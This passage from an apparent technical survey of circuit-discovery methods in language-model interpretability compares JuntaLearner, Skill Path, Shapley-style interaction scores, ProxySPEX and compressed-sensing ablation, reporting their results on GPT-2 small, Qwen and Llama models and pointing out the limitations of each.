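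Their method, JuntaLearner, replaces a test of every set with a search for the sets worth testing:

1. Give every head a number that controls how likely the search is to select it. All the numbers start equal.
2. Draw several sets of k heads, favouring heads with higher numbers.
3. Noise each set, with or without pinned witnesses, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Use gradients to adjust the numbers so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
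5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, the default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients they received throughout training.

Starting with large sets helps detect components that can substitute for each other. For the receiver min(A + B, 1), a search over single components finds no effect for A or B, but testing a set that contains both lowers the output by 1, so both receive credit.

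The patches in step 3 are exact, but the gradients in step 4 only estimate how the result would change if the search included a head slightly more or less, with the rest of the set already patched. The ranking therefore still relies on a linear approximation, although it averages that approximation over many contexts instead of taking it only in the intact model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction, and tracking which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, they used two measures:

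kill = drop when the circuit is patched / drop when every head is patched

net = kill on the target task, capped at 1 − average kill on the other tasks, counting negative values as 0

Kill measures how necessary the circuit is, and net measures how specific it is to the task. A circuit with a kill of 0.8 on its own task and an average of 0.3 on other tasks has a net of 0.5. Kill can exceed 1. For the hand-built IOI circuit, the drops of 4.75 and 3.68 reported earlier give a kill of 1.29.

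Each measure's summary is an average across circuit sizes that gives more weight to small circuits and caps each value at 1. The table shows the means of these averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution is another recent method that learns a ranking. It trains the ranking to preserve the model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is patched.

| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
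|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact noising effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Exact noising effect, ignoring sign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

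With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs almost the same as noising heads one at a time. Ignoring the sign of the noising effect hurts performance much more than ignoring interactions does. The tuned version does better, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings from dozens of candidates using the same scores reported in the table, so some of its lead may be due to chance. The best evidence for the method comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where even the single setting beat every baseline on all three measures when results were pooled across tasks.

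The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses, so witnesses can't explain the results for the single settings. Starting with large sets seems more useful. In a statistical model fitted to all the training runs, shrinking sets did better than single heads for every model and measure. All nine differences, however, were smaller than one standard deviation of the statistical model's uncertainty, so the trend is consistent but not firmly established.

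On the *MIB* benchmark, a single untuned run beat Matryoshka Attribution on kill and net. It also stayed much closer to the original model's performance, which Matryoshka Attribution's circuits often exceeded. However, Matryoshka Attribution reached good faithfulness with smaller circuits.

The compute JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, not on the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task it trained in 14–16 minutes, while exact noising of every head took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact noising. The main experiments covered only attention heads. The method outputs a single ranking, which doesn't show whether a highly ranked head matters alone or only together with others.

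### Giving the interaction its own node

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, change the graph instead of the search. An MLP layer reads the sum of the attention output a and the incoming stream x, and its nonlinearity prevents them from splitting its output into one part for each. They add a "compensation" term that makes the split exact:

mlp(a + x) = mlp(a) + mlp(x) + compensation

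Rearranging gives

compensation = mlp(a + x) − mlp(a) − mlp(x)

Apart from a constant, mlp(0), the compensation term is the interaction between a and x. With both inputs at 1, the toy receivers' outputs split as 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 for ADDER, 1 = 1 + 1 − 1 for OR, and 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 for AND, where the compensation term is the whole output.

In GPT-2 small, *Skill Path* divides each layer into 29 components that add up exactly to the layer's output, so the paper calls the decomposition lossless. The components include the 12 heads, 12 terms for what the MLP would do with each head's output alone, and two compensation terms. One compensation term covers interactions between the heads, and the other covers interactions between the heads' combined output and the incoming stream.

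But the paper searches for paths in a graph that has no edges to or from the compensation terms, even though the decomposition is exact only when those terms are included. A path can run through a head and then the MLP's response to that head alone, but never through the MLP's response to a combination.

Keeping the compensation terms would not make paths independent either, because each term depends on everything it compensates for, so removing one head changes it. The term for the heads also puts all 4,083 possible interactions among 12 heads into a single node. The paper argues that ablating a path leaves the components outside it unaffected, which can hold only if the compensation terms stay fixed or are ignored.

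Chen, Yang and colleagues test their paths by deleting them. For samples that involve copying from earlier text or following a pattern, removing the paths for any of six skills reduced agreement with the original output to 8% or less, while removing 500 random paths left it at 18–30%. The chosen paths clearly matter, but they may not be specific to one skill, because deleting the paths for one skill also destroyed the other five. The researchers argue that complex skills contain simpler ones, which would explain this, but so would general damage to the model. The search also takes a lot of compute, because the graph has 44,616 possible edges and the researchers repeat the search for every ten samples.

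### Scores from game theory

The Shapley value, which economists use to divide a team's earnings among members who depend on one another, gives each member the average of what they add over every order in which the team could assemble. For min(A + B, 1), A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Inputs to the AND and ADDER receivers also get 0.5. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values always add up to the total, but they may not show how the inputs combine.

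Shapley interaction scores supply the missing information by adding a number for each pair. In the toy cases, this number is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for ADDER. Möbius coefficients, the interaction terms in the expansion of a joint effect, do the same for sets of any size.

Pair scores misrepresent effects that need three components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Some standard scores give every pair zero, so nothing appears to interact. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4, so pairs appear to interact when they don't.

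Their alternative is to record how a component's contribution varies with its context. For each set of other components left intact, they measure how much adding the component improves the result. They then define

unique = smallest gain in any context

redundant = gain when all the others are ablated − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain when all the others are ablated

Using the output itself as the result, these definitions separate the toy receivers cleanly:

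| Receiver | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With only two components, this is the same information as the noising and denoising effects. With more, it also covers every context in between. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. The table gives each head's gain in logit difference:

| Head | Others ablated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
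|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 9.6, name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 10.0, name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 4.11, previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

Heads 9.9 and 4.11 look unimportant alone but contribute about half a logit in combination with certain other heads. The results for pairs also fit what each group of heads does. Induction and S-inhibition heads are synergistic, as expected if one supplies the other's signal. The duplicate-token head and the induction head are redundant, consistent with their carrying the same signal by two routes.

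The smallest and largest gains are extremes over 512 contexts, so they show what is possible for a head rather than what is typical, and noise tends to exaggerate them. None of the documented backup heads are among the ten, so they stay intact and can compensate in all 1,024 runs. Aghilar and colleagues link head 9.6's negative value to backup behaviour, but this experiment did not test that link by removing the backups.

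### Fitting a model to random sets

Enumeration stops being practical at about 20 components. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead patches random sets and trains a second, simpler model to predict the result from the list of components left intact. The second model uses boosted decision trees, which can represent interactions. Formulas then convert the trees into Shapley, Möbius and other scores, so all of them can be computed from one batch of runs.

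This works if only a few interactions matter and large ones come with smaller ones among the same components. If A, B and C interact strongly, for example, some of the pairs among them should interact too. Butler and colleagues found that at least 80% of the expected smaller interactions were present in two tasks, but the components there were words and image patches, not attention heads. In their simulations, the trees did worse when this pattern was absent, as it is in the three-input function above, which has no smaller interactions.

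They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on history questions, taking three layers, or 96 heads, at a time. For the same number of heads kept, the heads it selected preserved more accuracy than those selected by a linear model or the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, especially within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so interactions between them must arise after that layer. Few layers follow the deepest heads, so some of their interactions may come from measuring accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong.

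*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether modelling interactions is worthwhile. It also ablates many heads at once but fits a linear model without interaction terms. It needed 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and find five that matter for maths problems. *ProxySPEX* achieved a similar result with 500 evaluations on only 96 heads, although its original experiments used 5,000 evaluations.

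A linear fit to random sets of heads can detect heads that scoring one at a time misses. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce an output of 1. Noising one alone has an effect of 0, because the other two remain. If the random sets keep each head half the time, a head changes the output only when both others are missing, which happens a quarter of the time, so the linear model gives each head a score of 0.25. Three heads that each add 0.25 regardless of the others would get the same scores, so the fit is enough for choosing heads to disable but not for working out how they combine.
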